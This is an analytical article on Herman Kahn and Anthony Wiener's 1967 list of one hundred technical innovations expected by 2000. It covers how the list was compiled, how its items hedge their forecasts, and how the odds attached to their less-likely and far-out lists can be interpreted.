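# Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list of one hundred technical innovations likely by 2000

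## Where the list came from and how its items were chosen

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony J. Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American policy research organisation, published a numbered list of one hundred technical innovations that they expected before the end of the century. The entries range from lasers and high-strength materials to pocket telephones, weather control, human hibernation and permanent bases on the Moon. They published the list first in the summer issue of the journal *Daedalus* and then, slightly reworded, in their book *The Year 2000*, where two shorter lists of less probable developments follow it. All hundred items share one deadline, which has passed, so a reader can check which came true.

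Kahn, born in 1922, worked as a physicist and military analyst at RAND, the research arm of the US Air Force, from 1948 to 1961, and became well known for his writing on nuclear war. He co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, and in the mid-1960s his interest moved from strategy to the long-range future. Wiener, eight years younger, chaired the institute's Research Management Council.

Kahn and Wiener wrote for the Commission on the Year 2000, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up with money from the Carnegie Corporation. The commission's chairman, the Columbia sociologist Daniel Bell, wanted it to identify social problems early enough for governments to plan. The members first met in full in October 1965. They then decided that they needed "baselines for the future", a compilation of likely and possible developments from which they could work out policy consequences, and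 they gave the job to Kahn, a fellow member. Bell recounts this decision in his introduction to *The Year 2000*, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The commission's first papers filled an issue of the Academy's journal, *Daedalus*, titled *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). Kahn and Wiener's article runs to twenty-eight pages, and the list takes up about six of them. Most of the article concerns what they called the surprise-free projection, a forecast that continues current trends and leaves out dramatic upsets such as invasion, revolution or depression. Such a projection also took in whatever evidence and theory shaped expectations at the time. Their surprise-free figure for world population in 2000 was 6.4 billion, while a "naive" projection gave about 7.2 billion.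 In the book they explain that a surprise-free projection may have far less than one chance in a hundred of coming true and still be more probable than any of 999 rivals.

Kahn and Wiener identified thirteen long-running trends in Western society, among them the accumulation of scientific and technical knowledge. They included the list of one hundred innovations as an illustration, to give "a quick impression" of science and technology in the last third of the century. They allowed that their surprise-free projections might well be improbable as a whole, but they presented each innovation on the list as likely or better.

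### The two printings

Kahn and Wiener described the likelihood of these innovations inconsistently. The Daedalus version is headed "One Hundred Technical Innovations Likely in the Next Thirty-Three Years", but the sentence introducing it is more confident, describing areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur". For the book, they strengthened the heading to "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century" and weakened the introductory sentence to call innovation in these areas "probable", which made the sentence less confident than the heading. The headings alone therefore don't establish how sure Kahn and Wiener were.

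The items themselves changed only slightly between the Daedalus version and the book. Item 70 was "simple inexpensive video recording and playing" in Daedalus. Kahn and Wiener added "home" in the book, which makes it a claim about consumers instead of broadcasters or firms. Item 87 was just "programmed dreams" in Daedalus, but in the book the dreams are stimulated and planned, and only "perhaps" programmed. In item 76, on computers as intellectual and professional assistants, "literary research" became "literature search", a different and much easier task for a machine. Someone scoring item 70 or item 87 could reach a different verdict depending on which version they used.

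### What earned an item its place

Kahn and Wiener required each item to be enough, by itself, to make a significant change, and they excluded obvious minor improvements on what already existed. They then named five ways in which an innovation might matter and gave an example of each. The examples correspond to items on the list but do not quote them.

| How an innovation might matter | Kahn and Wiener's example | Nearest item in the hundred |
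|---|---|---|
| It is spectacular | Crossing an ocean by rocket in twenty or thirty minutes, where a supersonic aircraft needs two or three hours | None of its own; item 5 includes giant supersonic jets |
| It is everywhere | Widespread use of paper clothes | Item 3, super-performance fabrics, papers included |
| It makes many other things possible | "Super materials" | Items 2 and 4, structural and other new materials |
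| It raises productivity in general | Cybernation, meaning automation under computer control | Item 28, automation and cybernation in management and production |
| It matters greatly to particular people | Convenient artificial kidneys | Item 14, mechanical substitutes for organs, senses and limbs |

The examples are mostly more specific than the items. It is easy to check whether a convenient artificial kidney exists, but item 14 covers any extensive use of mechanical aids to the body. Kahn and Wiener describe the hundred as "areas" in which innovation will occur, which fits this looseness. Predicting innovation in an area is much safer than predicting that a certain device will work by a certain year, and some entries are so broad that it is hard to see how they could have failed. Examples include new techniques in the education of children (item 43) and major improvements in earth-moving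 and construction equipment (item 65). Item 65 also fits poorly with the rule against mere improvements.

The five grounds are also very permissive when taken together. An innovation could qualify by affecting almost everybody, by affecting a few patients, or simply by being striking. The grounds were meant to exclude trivial innovations, but Kahn and Wiener could not have used them to judge which of two important technologies was more probable. The article does not explain how they made that judgement.

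### Progress, controversy and the remaining fifty

Kahn and Wiener sorted the first half of the list by how welcome the innovations would be. They did not arrange the hundred items by field, date or probability.

Kahn and Wiener thought most people would count items 1 to 25 as unambiguous progress. They wrote that there would probably be agreement on this, "at least for those who are in favor of 'progress'", but acknowledged possible exceptions. Lasers might make an effective defence against ballistic missiles possible and so speed up the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and an expansion of tropical farming and forestry could shift economic and military power between parts of the world.

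Items 26 to 50 are the controversial ones, where many people would argue that government ought to restrain or discourage either the innovation or its spread. Kahn and Wiener listed the dangers they had in mind:

- faster nuclear proliferation;
- loss of privacy;
- excessive power over individuals, whether in government or private hands;
- centralisation that leaves a society vulnerable and open to deception;
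- new capabilities that are dangerous in themselves;
- change too violent for people to adjust to smoothly;
- decisions that nobody can avoid, but that are too complex and far-reaching to entrust to anyone's judgement.

Kahn and Wiener did not say which danger belongs to which item. The danger is fairly clear for item 29, the gathering of personal and business records in fast data processors, and item 30, further techniques for watching and controlling people. For other items, the distinction between welcome and controversial could be fine. Hibernation for hours or days, for medical purposes, is item 19 and counts as welcome, while hibernation for months or years is item 35 and counts as controversial. They also list new techniques for teaching adults as welcome but new techniques for teaching children as controversial.

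The last fifty items follow no such principle. Kahn and Wiener included them because they were interesting in themselves and to show that one can produce a list of a hundred "almost certain" and "very significant" innovations "fairly easily" (the quotation marks around the two adjectives are theirs). A high number therefore doesn't mean that an item is harmless or that they doubted it. Item 98, for example, is new methods of lethal biological and chemical warfare. Their wish to show how easily such a list can be made is awkward for a forecast that people later scored item by item.

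### Who helped, and what the procedure lacked

In a footnote, Kahn and Wiener thank Jane Kahn, John Menke, Robert Prehoda and G. Harry Stine for useful suggestions. They do not give affiliations or say who suggested what.

Prehoda was a chemist who had worked mainly on rocket and ramjet propulsion and who wrote about technological forecasting. In *Interview with Robert W. Prehoda* (Cryonics Reports, 1969), he described taking part in research on natural hibernation and in partly successful attempts to induce it in animals that do not hibernate. He had just published a book on what it would take to achieve human hibernation and suspended animation. He also expected scientists in the 1970s to recognise the theory that ageing results from the cross-linking of molecules as the most momentous discovery of the century. Stine was a pioneer of model rocketry and a science writer who moved in the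 same circles. A few months after the list appeared, he reviewed Prehoda's forecasting book for the science-fiction magazine Analog, in *Review of the nonfiction work “Designing the Future”* (1968). Both men knew a lot about technology, but they were also enthusiasts and so provided little check on optimism.

Kahn and Wiener could have used a more systematic procedure. Time's *The Futurists* (1966), an essay on the new profession, contrasts Kahn's scenario writing with RAND's Delphi method, in which researchers repeatedly put the same questions to a range of experts until their forecasts nearly agree. Kahn almost certainly knew of the results, because the commission had sent all its members RAND's long-range forecasting study as background reading. But he and Wiener report no poll of their own. Their looser rule was that, for each item, one could find "a responsible opinion" that success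 before 2000 was very likely, and they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these opinions. This is a low bar, because for almost any technology under development, some competent person, often the developer, believes it will work.

The list also gives no dates for individual items. They share one deadline, and the book remarks only that success would usually come "long before" it, so readers can't tell a technology expected in 1970 from one expected in 1999. Kahn and Wiener set no test of fulfilment either. Item 16 is "relatively effective" control of appetite and weight, and item 31 is "some control" of weather or climate, but readers must decide for themselves how effective or how much.

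### Iklé's complaint

The same issue of Daedalus contains an essay by Fred Charles Iklé, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a fellow member of the commission. His criticism could apply to lists of this kind, although he does not mention this one. Iklé asked how anyone can tell a good prediction from a bad one, and answered that it depends on what the prediction is for. A "guiding prediction", as he called it, sets out the consequences of different courses of action so that people can choose among them. It can leave out anything their choice would not affect. Other predictions merely entertain, or satisfy a wish to know where the world is heading. Iklé complained that much of the writing on the future at the time was "nothing but collections of random predictions", pleasant to read but without any effect on what people would do.

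By that standard, most of the hundred items do badly. Kahn and Wiener predict technologies but seldom say what anyone might do to hasten, prevent or prepare for them. The list is not even a good guessing game in Iklé's sense, because it offers no clear way of finding out who was right. The controversial items do better, since Kahn and Wiener at least ask whether government should hold them back, but they do not answer the question.

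In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener deny that they are trying to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. They say the work makes for good lectures and conversation, can change basic assumptions, and provides a setting for studies of the next five or ten years, which do influence policy. They also hoped to leave policy-makers better able to cope with whatever future arrived. Kahn was franker in a lecture at Tufts University about the same research. He admitted to an element of play, said that his institute worked on a grant because it could promise no deliverable, and conceded that "we don't trust the kind of guidance we get", at least as yet.

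This is a fair defence of the book as a whole but a poor one of the list, because a statement that something will almost certainly happen by 2000 is a prediction, whatever Kahn and Wiener say about their larger purpose. Muehlhauser resolves the contradiction by taking the denial to cover the large political and economic scenarios and not the many concrete claims. That seems the most sensible reading, but it does not answer Iklé's objection that, although the hundred items can be right or wrong, it is hard to say what decision the list was meant to inform.

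In his opening essay in Daedalus, Bell wrote that no reliable method of forecasting existed, even for technology, and he regretted the public's appetite for gadgets. He recalled that magazines had once promised that small electric motors would transform daily life, and that the result had been electric toothbrushes and carving knives. He expected the press to turn the year 2000 into a craze.

On 16 August 1967 the New Zealand newspaper The Press ran the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, a story from the New York Times News Service, with "Home Computers, Disappearance Of Privacy" in the headline. The story covers the list in one sentence, crediting it to Kahn alone and naming four of the hundred items: a pocket telephone, home computers, programmed dreams, and artificial moons to light large areas at night. In the Daedalus version, item 81 forecasts personal pagers and adds, in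 brackets, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones". The newspaper story omits the pagers and includes the pocket telephone without the "perhaps".

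## What the hundred items predicted, field by field

Kahn and Wiener's entries on computing and medicine are scattered throughout the list. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), which scored the list, sorts the entries into nine fields. Neither those fields nor the five broader ones in this table are Kahn and Wiener's. The paraphrases follow the *Daedalus* version, with item numbers in brackets.

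| Field | Items |
|---|---|
| **Computing, communications and automation** | |
| Computers and data | Centralised or linked personal and business records (29); automated credit, audit and banking (57); business data processing (74); metered shared computers (75); computers as professional assistants (76); home computers (84); home education by video and computer (86) |
| Communications and media | Three-dimensional pictures, films and television (24); cheap video recording (70); cheap high-capacity communication, local to worldwide (71); wired video and facsimile (72); pagers and other personal electronics (81); satellite broadcasts direct to homes (82); tiny cheap televisions (83); cheap, fast copying (88); conference television (90) |
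| Automation and equipment | Cheap one-off products through computer analysis and automated production (20); automated housekeeping (25); automation and cybernation (28); automated shops (54); robots and machines "slaved" to humans (55); long-life equipment without maintenance (85); fluid amplifiers (89) |
| **Biology, medicine and food** | |
| The body | Fewer hereditary and congenital defects (13); mechanical organs, senses and limbs (14); appetite and weight control (16); short hibernation (19); long hibernation (35); better birth control (38); choosing a child's sex (40); improved sex change (41); other genetic influence on a person's constitution (42); longer life and slower ageing (44); good medical care in underdeveloped areas (46); simple, lasting cosmetic changes (49); more organ transplants (50); new ways to keep fit or gain physical skills (66) |
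| The mind | Controlled relaxation and sleep (21); electronic communication with the brain (34); drugs for mood, alertness and fantasy (39); harmless overindulgence (48); chemical aids to memory and learning (58); chemical control of some mental illness and senility (62); aids to analytical ability (63); programmed dreams (87) |
| Food, plants and microbes | More tropical farming and forestry (8); improved plants and animals (18); synthetic food and drink (45); extensive genetic control of plants and animals (96); biological processing of minerals (100) |
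| **Energy and resources** | New power sources for fixed installations (9) and ground transport (10); new uses of the oceans (23); widespread nuclear reactors (26); nuclear explosives for digging, mining and power (27); commercial shale oil (67); large-scale desalination (73); cheap transuranic and other exotic elements (77); individual power sources for lights and appliances (92) |
| **Weapons, policing and control** | Surveillance and control techniques (30); "educational" and propaganda techniques (33); cheap or excessively destructive strategic weapons (36); counterinsurgency techniques (37); space defence (78); cheap ground-based missile defence (79); punishment without prisons (91); non-lethal (97) and lethal (98) biological and chemical methods |
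| **Everything else** | |
| Materials and building | Lasers and masers, their microwave equivalent (1); very strong or heat-resistant structural materials (2); super-performance fabrics (3); materials for equipment (4); commercial shaped charges (6); domes, thin shells and similar architecture (22); more underground buildings (59); new building materials and interiors (60); widespread cryogenics, the use of extreme cold (61); cheap, rapid tunnelling (64); better earth-moving equipment (65); very cheap buildings (80) |
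| Transport | New aircraft and hovercraft (5); new ships and submarines (12); transport tunnels (56); individual flying platforms (69); cheap worldwide transport (93); cheap transport without roads (94) |
| Space and the sea | Permanent bases in orbit and on the Moon, interplanetary travel (51); space life-support methods used on Earth (52); permanent undersea dwellings (53); recoverable rocket boosters (68); artificial moons for lighting (99) |
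| Environment | Better weather forecasts (7); mapping and prospecting by high-altitude camera (11); ways to preserve or improve the environment (15); some control of weather or climate (31); other changes to the whole environment (32); responsive, controlled surroundings (47) |
| Education | New techniques for teaching adults (17), children (43) and languages (95) |

### Shared computers and home computers

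In item 75, Kahn and Wiener expected homes and businesses to buy time by the meter on shared, interconnected computers. Greenberger (1964) had already discussed the idea in *The Computers of Tomorrow*, comparing computing with electricity. Three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about thirty thousand additions. Computing was hard to sell in small amounts because existing machines were not built for sharing, and supervising many users and moving their programs in and out of memory could raise the cost several times over. Greenberger expected better machines to solve this, and thought that one or two giant firms would probably dominate a private industry of "information utilities". Bell, in his essay in Daedalus, also foresaw a national computer utility, with tens of thousands of terminals in homes and offices, a modest number for a country that then had about 195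 million people.

Item 84, by contrast, is a home computer that runs the household and communicates with the outside world. The two forecasts are compatible if the home machine is a simple controller that also serves as a terminal for the shared computer, which may be what Kahn and Wiener had in mind. But a household has little reason to rent time on a shared computer if its own can do everything it needs. By listing both, they avoided saying where the computing would take place.

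Kahn and Wiener were more specific about communication links. Item 71 is cheap, high-capacity communication by satellite, laser and "light pipes", which guide light as optical fibres do. Item 72 adds video over wires, rapid facsimile and possibly library material, news and instantaneous mail. Item 81 is best known for its pocket telephone, which is qualified with "perhaps", but it also includes, without that qualification, personal electronic equipment for computing and data-processing. These entries cover much of what people later did online, although nothing on the list connects them.

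Item 76 is the broadest claim about what computers would do. It lists nine kinds of work, including translation, teaching, medical diagnosis, crime detection and design, and adds that computers would serve "to some degree, as a general intellectual collaborator". This was fairly cautious for the time, given that Kahn and Wiener allowed thirty-three years for it. Michael (1962), in *Cybernation*, reported that computers could already translate tolerably and write mediocre television dramas. He expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would think originally as well as most middle-level employees were expected to.

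### Cybernation, records and privacy

Michael invented the word "cybernation" because he was tired of writing "automation and computers". His word covers both, so "automation and cybernation" in item 28 is partly redundant. Kahn and Wiener probably meant that computers would spread through management as well as the factory. Some of this had already begun. Michael described a lathe that measured each part it made, corrected for wear, replaced its own cutting tools and ran for five to eight hours with only an occasional check. The US government was using 524 computers.

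Michael also explains why an item about efficient production could count as controversial. He feared unemployment among factory workers, service workers and middle managers, and thought competition would leave firms little choice but to automate. He also worried about control, and quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that operators might not understand a machine's course well enough to intervene before it did harm.

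Kahn and Wiener placed automation, linked personal records and surveillance (items 28 to 30) among the controversial items. They listed home computers, shared computers and the "intellectual collaborator" later, in the half of the list where they labeled nothing as welcome or controversial.

The list's separation of item 29 from items 57 and 75 is hard to defend. Greenberger expected the information utility to produce centralised records in the ordinary course of business. A shopper would insert a card, sometimes called a "money key", into a terminal, and a central computer would record the purchase and update the shopper's balance. This is close to item 57, automated credit and banking. The utility could then earn more by selling the data to researchers, companies and planners. Greenberger admitted that combining computer-managed markets with computer-regulated credit might sound "more than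 a bit Orwellian", but thought the potential for good enormous. If shared computing worked this way, items 57 and 75 would help to bring about item 29. The headline in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, which put home computers beside the disappearance of privacy, was closer to Greenberger's account than the order of the list was.

Kahn and Wiener listed widespread use of fluid amplifiers as likely by 2000 (item 89). A fluid amplifier uses a weak jet of gas or liquid to deflect a stronger one, so that a small signal controls a large flow, much as in a transistor. Engineers can build logic circuits from these amplifiers without any moving parts. The circuits are useful where radiation or electromagnetic interference would disrupt electronics, but that is a narrower use than Kahn and Wiener forecast.

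### Biology, medicine and food

Thirteen of the twenty-five controversial items concern the body, the mind or food. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected more argument over biology than over computers or weapons. They classed a major reduction in hereditary and congenital defects (item 13) as welcome but other genetic influence over a person's "basic constitution" (item 42) as controversial, roughly separating preventing disease from designing people. Choosing a child's sex (item 40) and stimulating the brain electronically (item 34) are also unsurprising choices for the controversial group.

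It is also puzzling that Kahn and Wiener class synthetic food (item 45) and "high quality" medical care for underdeveloped areas (item 46) as controversial. They don't say why, but one guess is that they thought synthetic food would ruin farmers and better medicine would speed up population growth.

In item 44, Kahn and Wiener listed a substantial rise in life expectancy, the postponement of ageing and "limited rejuvenation". This optimism extended beyond futurists. Bell, who was sceptical about gadgets, also wrote that prolonging life by controlling ageing "may be at hand".

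The items on the mind are less clear. Kahn and Wiener expected drugs for fatigue, mood, personality and fantasies (item 39), chemicals for better memory (item 58), and mechanical and chemical methods for improving analytical ability "more or less directly" (item 63). Item 63 is hard to judge because both a pocket calculator and a cup of coffee could arguably count. They also expected "nonharmful" methods of "overindulging" (item 48, quotation marks in the original), but gave no example of what people would overindulge in.

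### Energy and Project Plowshare

Some of the new power sources in item 9 generate electricity without a turbine. In magnetohydrodynamic generation, a hot, electrically conducting gas produces a current by flowing through a magnetic field. The generator has no moving parts to overheat, so it can run at very high temperatures and, in theory, very efficiently. Thermionic devices use the electrons that a heated surface gives off, and thermoelectric devices use a temperature difference across suitable materials.

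Nuclear reactors (item 26) were a more established technology, but Kahn and Wiener had reason to call their spread controversial. In one of the commission's discussions, Kahn said experts had predicted that Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, would help spread nuclear weapons, and he complained that its promoters had never bothered to check.

Item 27 is the use of nuclear explosives for excavation and mining, for generating power, for creating extreme temperatures and pressures, and as a source of neutrons or other radiation. In 1967 this was close to a description of an existing government programme, Project Plowshare. The US Atomic Energy Commission had announced it in June 1958 and named it after the biblical verse about beating swords into plowshares.

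According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the planners had two main kinds of work in mind. Explosions could dig canals, harbours, railway cuttings and open-pit mines, and deeply buried explosions could shatter rock in place. Natural gas would then flow more easily through the cracks, or miners could dissolve metal out of broken ore without first bringing it to the surface. Planners also hoped to fracture oil shale and heat it underground to extract the oil. Project Bronco, a blast planned for Colorado, would have advanced both item 27 and item 67, commercial shale oil, but it never took place, according to *The Off-Site Plowshare and Vela Uniform Programs*.

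By the end of June 1967 the commission had carried out seventeen of its eventual twenty-seven Plowshare tests. In the first, Gnome, it exploded a three-kiloton device in a salt bed in New Mexico in December 1961 to study heat, isotope production and neutron physics. In the second, Sedan, it tested excavation in Nevada with a 104-kiloton explosion. These two tests covered most of item 27. Several others were meant to produce heavy elements, which bears on item 77, the cheap supply of elements heavier than uranium.

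The economic argument for nuclear explosions was also serious. *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) cites a 1967 report suggesting that using them in unproductive gas fields could add at least eighteen years to the national gas supply. But the problems were already visible. Gnome had leaked radiation into the air, and Inupiat residents of Point Hope, Alaska, had organised against Project Chariot, a plan to blast a harbour about 48 kilometres from their community. The 1963 test ban treaty prohibited explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, and debris from the 1965 Palanquin test nearly drifted into Canada.

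The first gas experiment, Gasbuggy, followed in December 1967, a few months after the list appeared. The 29-kiloton explosion created the expected underground chamber, but the gas contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the company never managed to sell it. Two more gas experiments ended the same way. By 1974 the gas work had cost about $82 million, and planners estimated that twenty-five years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that. The U.S. Department of Energy dates the end of the programme to 1975, while *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* gives 1977 and reports that the programme never demonstrated that large-scale nuclear excavation was feasible.

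Even so, it isn't obvious how to score item 27. Kahn and Wiener wrote only of the "use" of nuclear explosives, whereas in item 67 they specified *commercial* extraction of shale oil. Item 6 likewise specified *commercial* application of shaped charges, which are explosives that concentrate their force in one direction. On a very literal reading, the 1962 Sedan test had already satisfied part of item 27.

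### Weapons, policing and control

The military items range from cheap missile defence (item 79) to new lethal chemicals (item 98). Item 36 concerns weapons for "central war", the strategists' term for all-out war between the superpowers. Those weapons could be either cheap and widely available or excessively destructive, which are very different dangers. Item 37 forecasts relatively effective techniques against insurgents, and "perhaps also" techniques for them, so progress by either side could count as fulfilling it. Item 78, "space defense systems", doesn't specify what they would defend or against whom.

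Item 91 is an alternative to prison that uses "modern methods of surveillance, monitoring, and control". Kahn and Wiener used the same three nouns in item 30, where they classed such techniques as controversial. They may have thought supervision outside prison more humane than a cell, but item 91 depends on technology they had already marked as dangerous.

### Transport, space and the environment

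Item 5 lists ground-effect machines (hovercraft, which ride on a cushion of air), aircraft that take off vertically or from short runways, "superhelicopters" and giant supersonic jets. Bell mocked the media theorist Marshall McLuhan for predicting that hovercraft would make the wheel and the highway obsolete by 2000. Kahn and Wiener made no such claim, although they list inexpensive transport that needs neither roads nor other facilities as item 94.

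Item 32 covers "other" changes to or experiments with the environment as a whole. Its examples include radioactivity from nuclear explosions, the growing amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and the projects West Ford, Stormfury and "Starfire", which Kahn and Wiener don't explain. In West Ford, American researchers put a belt of tiny copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, and in Stormfury they tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding clouds. "Starfire" is probably a slip for Starfish Prime, a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962.

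Item 32's mention of rising carbon dioxide is striking for 1967, but the rise was already under way, so the mention was hardly a forecast. Kahn and Wiener listed the rise among the controversial items but did not say that it would warm the planet, even though the item just before it is about controlling the climate.

### How the wording protects the forecasts

Twenty-one of the hundred items begin with the word "new", and for some of these, novelty is almost the only requirement. One new exercise programme could satisfy item 66, on keeping physically fit, and one new language course could satisfy item 95 if it taught rapidly enough. Other items predict specific things that either exist or don't, such as a permanent base on the Moon (part of item 51), a permanently inhabited undersea installation (item 53) and satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers (item 82).

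About twenty items predict how far a technology will spread, using words such as "widespread", "extensive" or "general". These predictions are riskier than they look, because they can fail even if the device is invented. Fluid amplifiers already worked in 1967, but item 89 could still fail if few people bought them. However, Kahn and Wiener never say how much use counts as widespread, so a determined defender could argue that many of these items came true.

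The predictions about cost are also hard to judge. Ten items include the word "inexpensive", but only two give a price: under $20 for a small battery-operated television (item 83) and under one cent a page for black-and-white copying (item 88). Even these are open to dispute, because Kahn and Wiener do not say whether they meant 1967 prices, and American consumer prices rose roughly fivefold between 1967 and 2000. A television that cost $80 in 2000 would fail item 83 if the price is taken literally but pass if it is adjusted for inflation.

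Many items also bundle several claims under one number. Item 44 contains at least three: longer life, postponed ageing and limited rejuvenation. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all three would be about 51 per cent, and the chance of at least one about 99 per cent. Whether item 44 was a bold forecast or a nearly safe one therefore depends on how a scorer treats partial success, and Kahn and Wiener give no rule for that.

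Kahn and Wiener added some of their most interesting claims to items with a "perhaps" or a "possibly", including the pocket telephone in item 81, undersea colonies in item 53 and instantaneous mail in item 72. These additions can earn credit if they come true, but it would be harsh to mark the whole item wrong if they don't.

The hundred items overlap, so they are not a hundred separate forecasts. Extensive genetic control over plants and animals (item 96) would probably lead to improved ones (item 18). Cheap tunnelling (item 64) would make underground transport (item 56) and underground buildings (item 59) more attractive. If tunnelling stayed expensive, item 64 would fail and the other two would be less likely to come true.

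## The less likely and far-out lists and the odds attached to them

Kahn and Wiener gave odds for only one of the three lists in *The Year 2000*. After the hundred innovations, they listed twenty-five "less likely but important possibilities", to which they gave roughly even odds, and then ten far-out ones that they did not expect at all. The odds on the twenty-five suggest that they thought the innovations on the main list were more likely than not.

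### Twenty-five less likely possibilities

The grouping below is not Kahn and Wiener's. The numbers are those of the less likely list.

| Field | Less likely items |
|---|---|
| Minds and machines | "True" artificial intelligence (1); direct input into human memory (11); greater mental capacity through connecting the brain to a computer (12); a technological equivalent of telepathy (24); some direct control of a person's thoughts (25) |
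| Drugs and mental illness | Effective chemical or biological treatment for most mental illnesses (6); chemical or biological control of character or intelligence (14); a drug like soma, which keeps people content in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (23) |
| The body and reproduction | Artificially grown limbs and organs (3); almost complete control of marginal changes in heredity (7); suspended animation for years or centuries (8); mammals, perhaps humans, that breathe fluid (10); major rejuvenation or vigorous lives of 100 to 150 years (13); laboratory conception and nurturing of animal, perhaps human, fetuses (22) |
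| Energy and materials | Practical use of sustained fusion for neutrons, energy or both (2); room-temperature superconductors (4); practical materials close to their theoretical limit of strength (9); electricity at less than 0.3 mill per kilowatt hour (18) |
| Transport and space | Major commercial or private use of rockets (5); automated highways (15); extensive moving pavements for local travel (16); substantial crewed installations on the Moon or planets (17); planetary engineering (20); modification of the solar system (21) |
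| The paranormal | Verification of some extrasensory phenomena (19) |

Most items on these lists are easier to check than the hundred likely ones. None begins with the word "new", and whether a room-temperature superconductor exists is a yes-or-no question. The grandest items are the vaguest, and Kahn and Wiener did not say, for example, how much of the solar system someone would have to modify to fulfil item 21. On a very literal reading, NASA fulfilled it in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortening its orbit by about half an hour.

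### Ten far-out possibilities

1. Life expectancy well beyond 150 years, or perhaps immortality
2. Almost complete genetic control of people who are still *Homo sapiens*
3. Changes to the human species so large that it is no longer *Homo sapiens*
4. Antigravity, or practical use of gravity waves
5. Travel between the stars
6. Electricity at less than 0.03 mill per kilowatt hour
7. Practical and routine use of extrasensory phenomena
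8. Laboratory creation of artificial living plants and animals
9. Lifetime immunisation against practically all diseases
10. Substantial bases or colonies on the Moon or planets

Kahn and Wiener called the far-out items "radical possibilities" and conceded that some hardly made sense. They did not believe that any would occur "by the year 2000, or perhaps ever". They listed them to suggest the kind of drastic change in the human condition that some people were already discussing.

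Kahn and Wiener defended the inclusion of antigravity in a footnote. As people usually imagine it, antigravity would make a perpetual-motion machine possible, because a weight shielded from gravity would take no energy to lift and would release energy when it fell. They did not consider this even a far-out possibility. They kept antigravity on the list, although it annoyed some of their physicist friends, as an example of a totally unexpected way to exploit a basic phenomenon.

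### From betting odds to probabilities

Kahn and Wiener described the twenty-five as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1:1, or a probability of 50 per cent. The factor of five must apply to the odds, since multiplying the probability by five would give 250 per cent. Dividing even odds by five gives 1:5 in favour, a probability of 1/6 (about 17 per cent), and multiplying them by five gives 5:1 in favour, a probability of 5/6 (about 83 per cent).

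Muehlhauser makes this conversion. Kahn and Wiener called the twenty-five "substantially less likely" than the items on the main list. Muehlhauser reasons that if some of the twenty-five had a probability as high as 5/6, and every one of the hundred was more likely than that, Kahn and Wiener should have expected at least 83 of the hundred to come true. He uses this to support a literal reading of their remark that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the optimistic opinions behind the main list.

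The inference is reasonable because the two lists are consecutive, Kahn and Wiener compared them explicitly, and a floor of 83 per cent fits the words "very likely" in the heading of the main list. Kahn also described single forecasts as bets. In his lecture at Tufts University, transcribed in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, he said that a simple pill for choosing a baby's sex was not quite an even-money bet by the end of the century. He reported that microbiologist friends expected two other methods within a decade or so. His odds for the pill fit the lists well, since item 40 of the main list is the general ability to choose a child's sex, and any particular method would be less probable.

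But the phrase may describe the twenty-five as a group, with "a factor of five" expressing how unsure Kahn and Wiener were about a typical member. In that case they were comparing averages, and some of the hundred could be less probable than some of the twenty-five. The lower limit of the range supports this reading. Applied to each item, it implies at least one chance in six that people would modify the solar system by 2000, and the same for proof of extrasensory perception, which it is hard to believe Kahn and Wiener meant. If they intended the lower limit only loosely, they probably intended the upper one loosely too.

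In his lecture, Kahn called hibernation "a serious possibility" and added that he was not sure how serious. That is much weaker than a 5/6 (83 per cent) chance, yet human hibernation appears twice among the hundred. He may have been thinking of suspended animation, because he went straight on to discuss people who have their bodies frozen at death. Even so, the remark makes it harder to treat 5/6 as a firm minimum for every item. It seems safer to conclude that Kahn and Wiener thought most of the hundred were at least that likely.

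The odds also allow a rough test of the less likely list. If each item had an even chance, about twelve or thirteen of the twenty-five should have come true by 2000. At one chance in six, about four should have. None indisputably did. Laboratory conception was routine by then, but it was only half of item 22, and whether drugs such as Prozac amounted to chemical control of character (item 14) is a matter of judgment. A generous scorer might count three or four successes, which would put the list near the bottom of its stated range.

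Kahn and Wiener gave no odds for the ten far-out items, but they did not believe any of them would happen, which implies very low odds for each. A forecaster who is 90 per cent sure that none of ten independent events will happen must give each only about one chance in a hundred. That is far below the one-in-six minimum for the less likely list, and Kahn and Wiener did not say where a development with, for example, a 5 or 10 per cent chance belonged.

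### The same idea on two or three lists

Kahn and Wiener often listed one idea more than once, asking for more each time.

| Idea | The hundred | Less likely | Far-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living on the Moon | Permanent installations (51) | Substantial installations (17) | Substantial bases or colonies (10) |
| Length of life | Longer life expectancy, postponed ageing, limited rejuvenation (44) | Major rejuvenation or vigorous lives of 100 to 150 years (13) | Well beyond 150 years (1) |
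| Heredity | Some genetic influence on a person's constitution (42) | Almost complete control of marginal changes (7) | Almost complete control (2); a species no longer human (3) |
| Price of electricity | None | Below 0.3 mill (18) | Below 0.03 mill (6) |
| Hibernation | Hours or days (19); months to years (35) | Suspended animation for years or centuries (8) | None |
| Mental illness | Better chemical control of some of it (62) | Effective treatment for most of it (6) | None |
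| Extrasensory phenomena | None | Verification (19) | Routine use (7) |
| Machine thinking | Computers as professional assistants (76) | "True" artificial intelligence (1) | None |

Kahn and Wiener were right to rank a colony on the Moon as less likely than a permanent installation there. A colony would include a permanent installation, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Forecasters often overrate the more specific outcome, because a detailed and dramatic story can seem more believable than a plain one.

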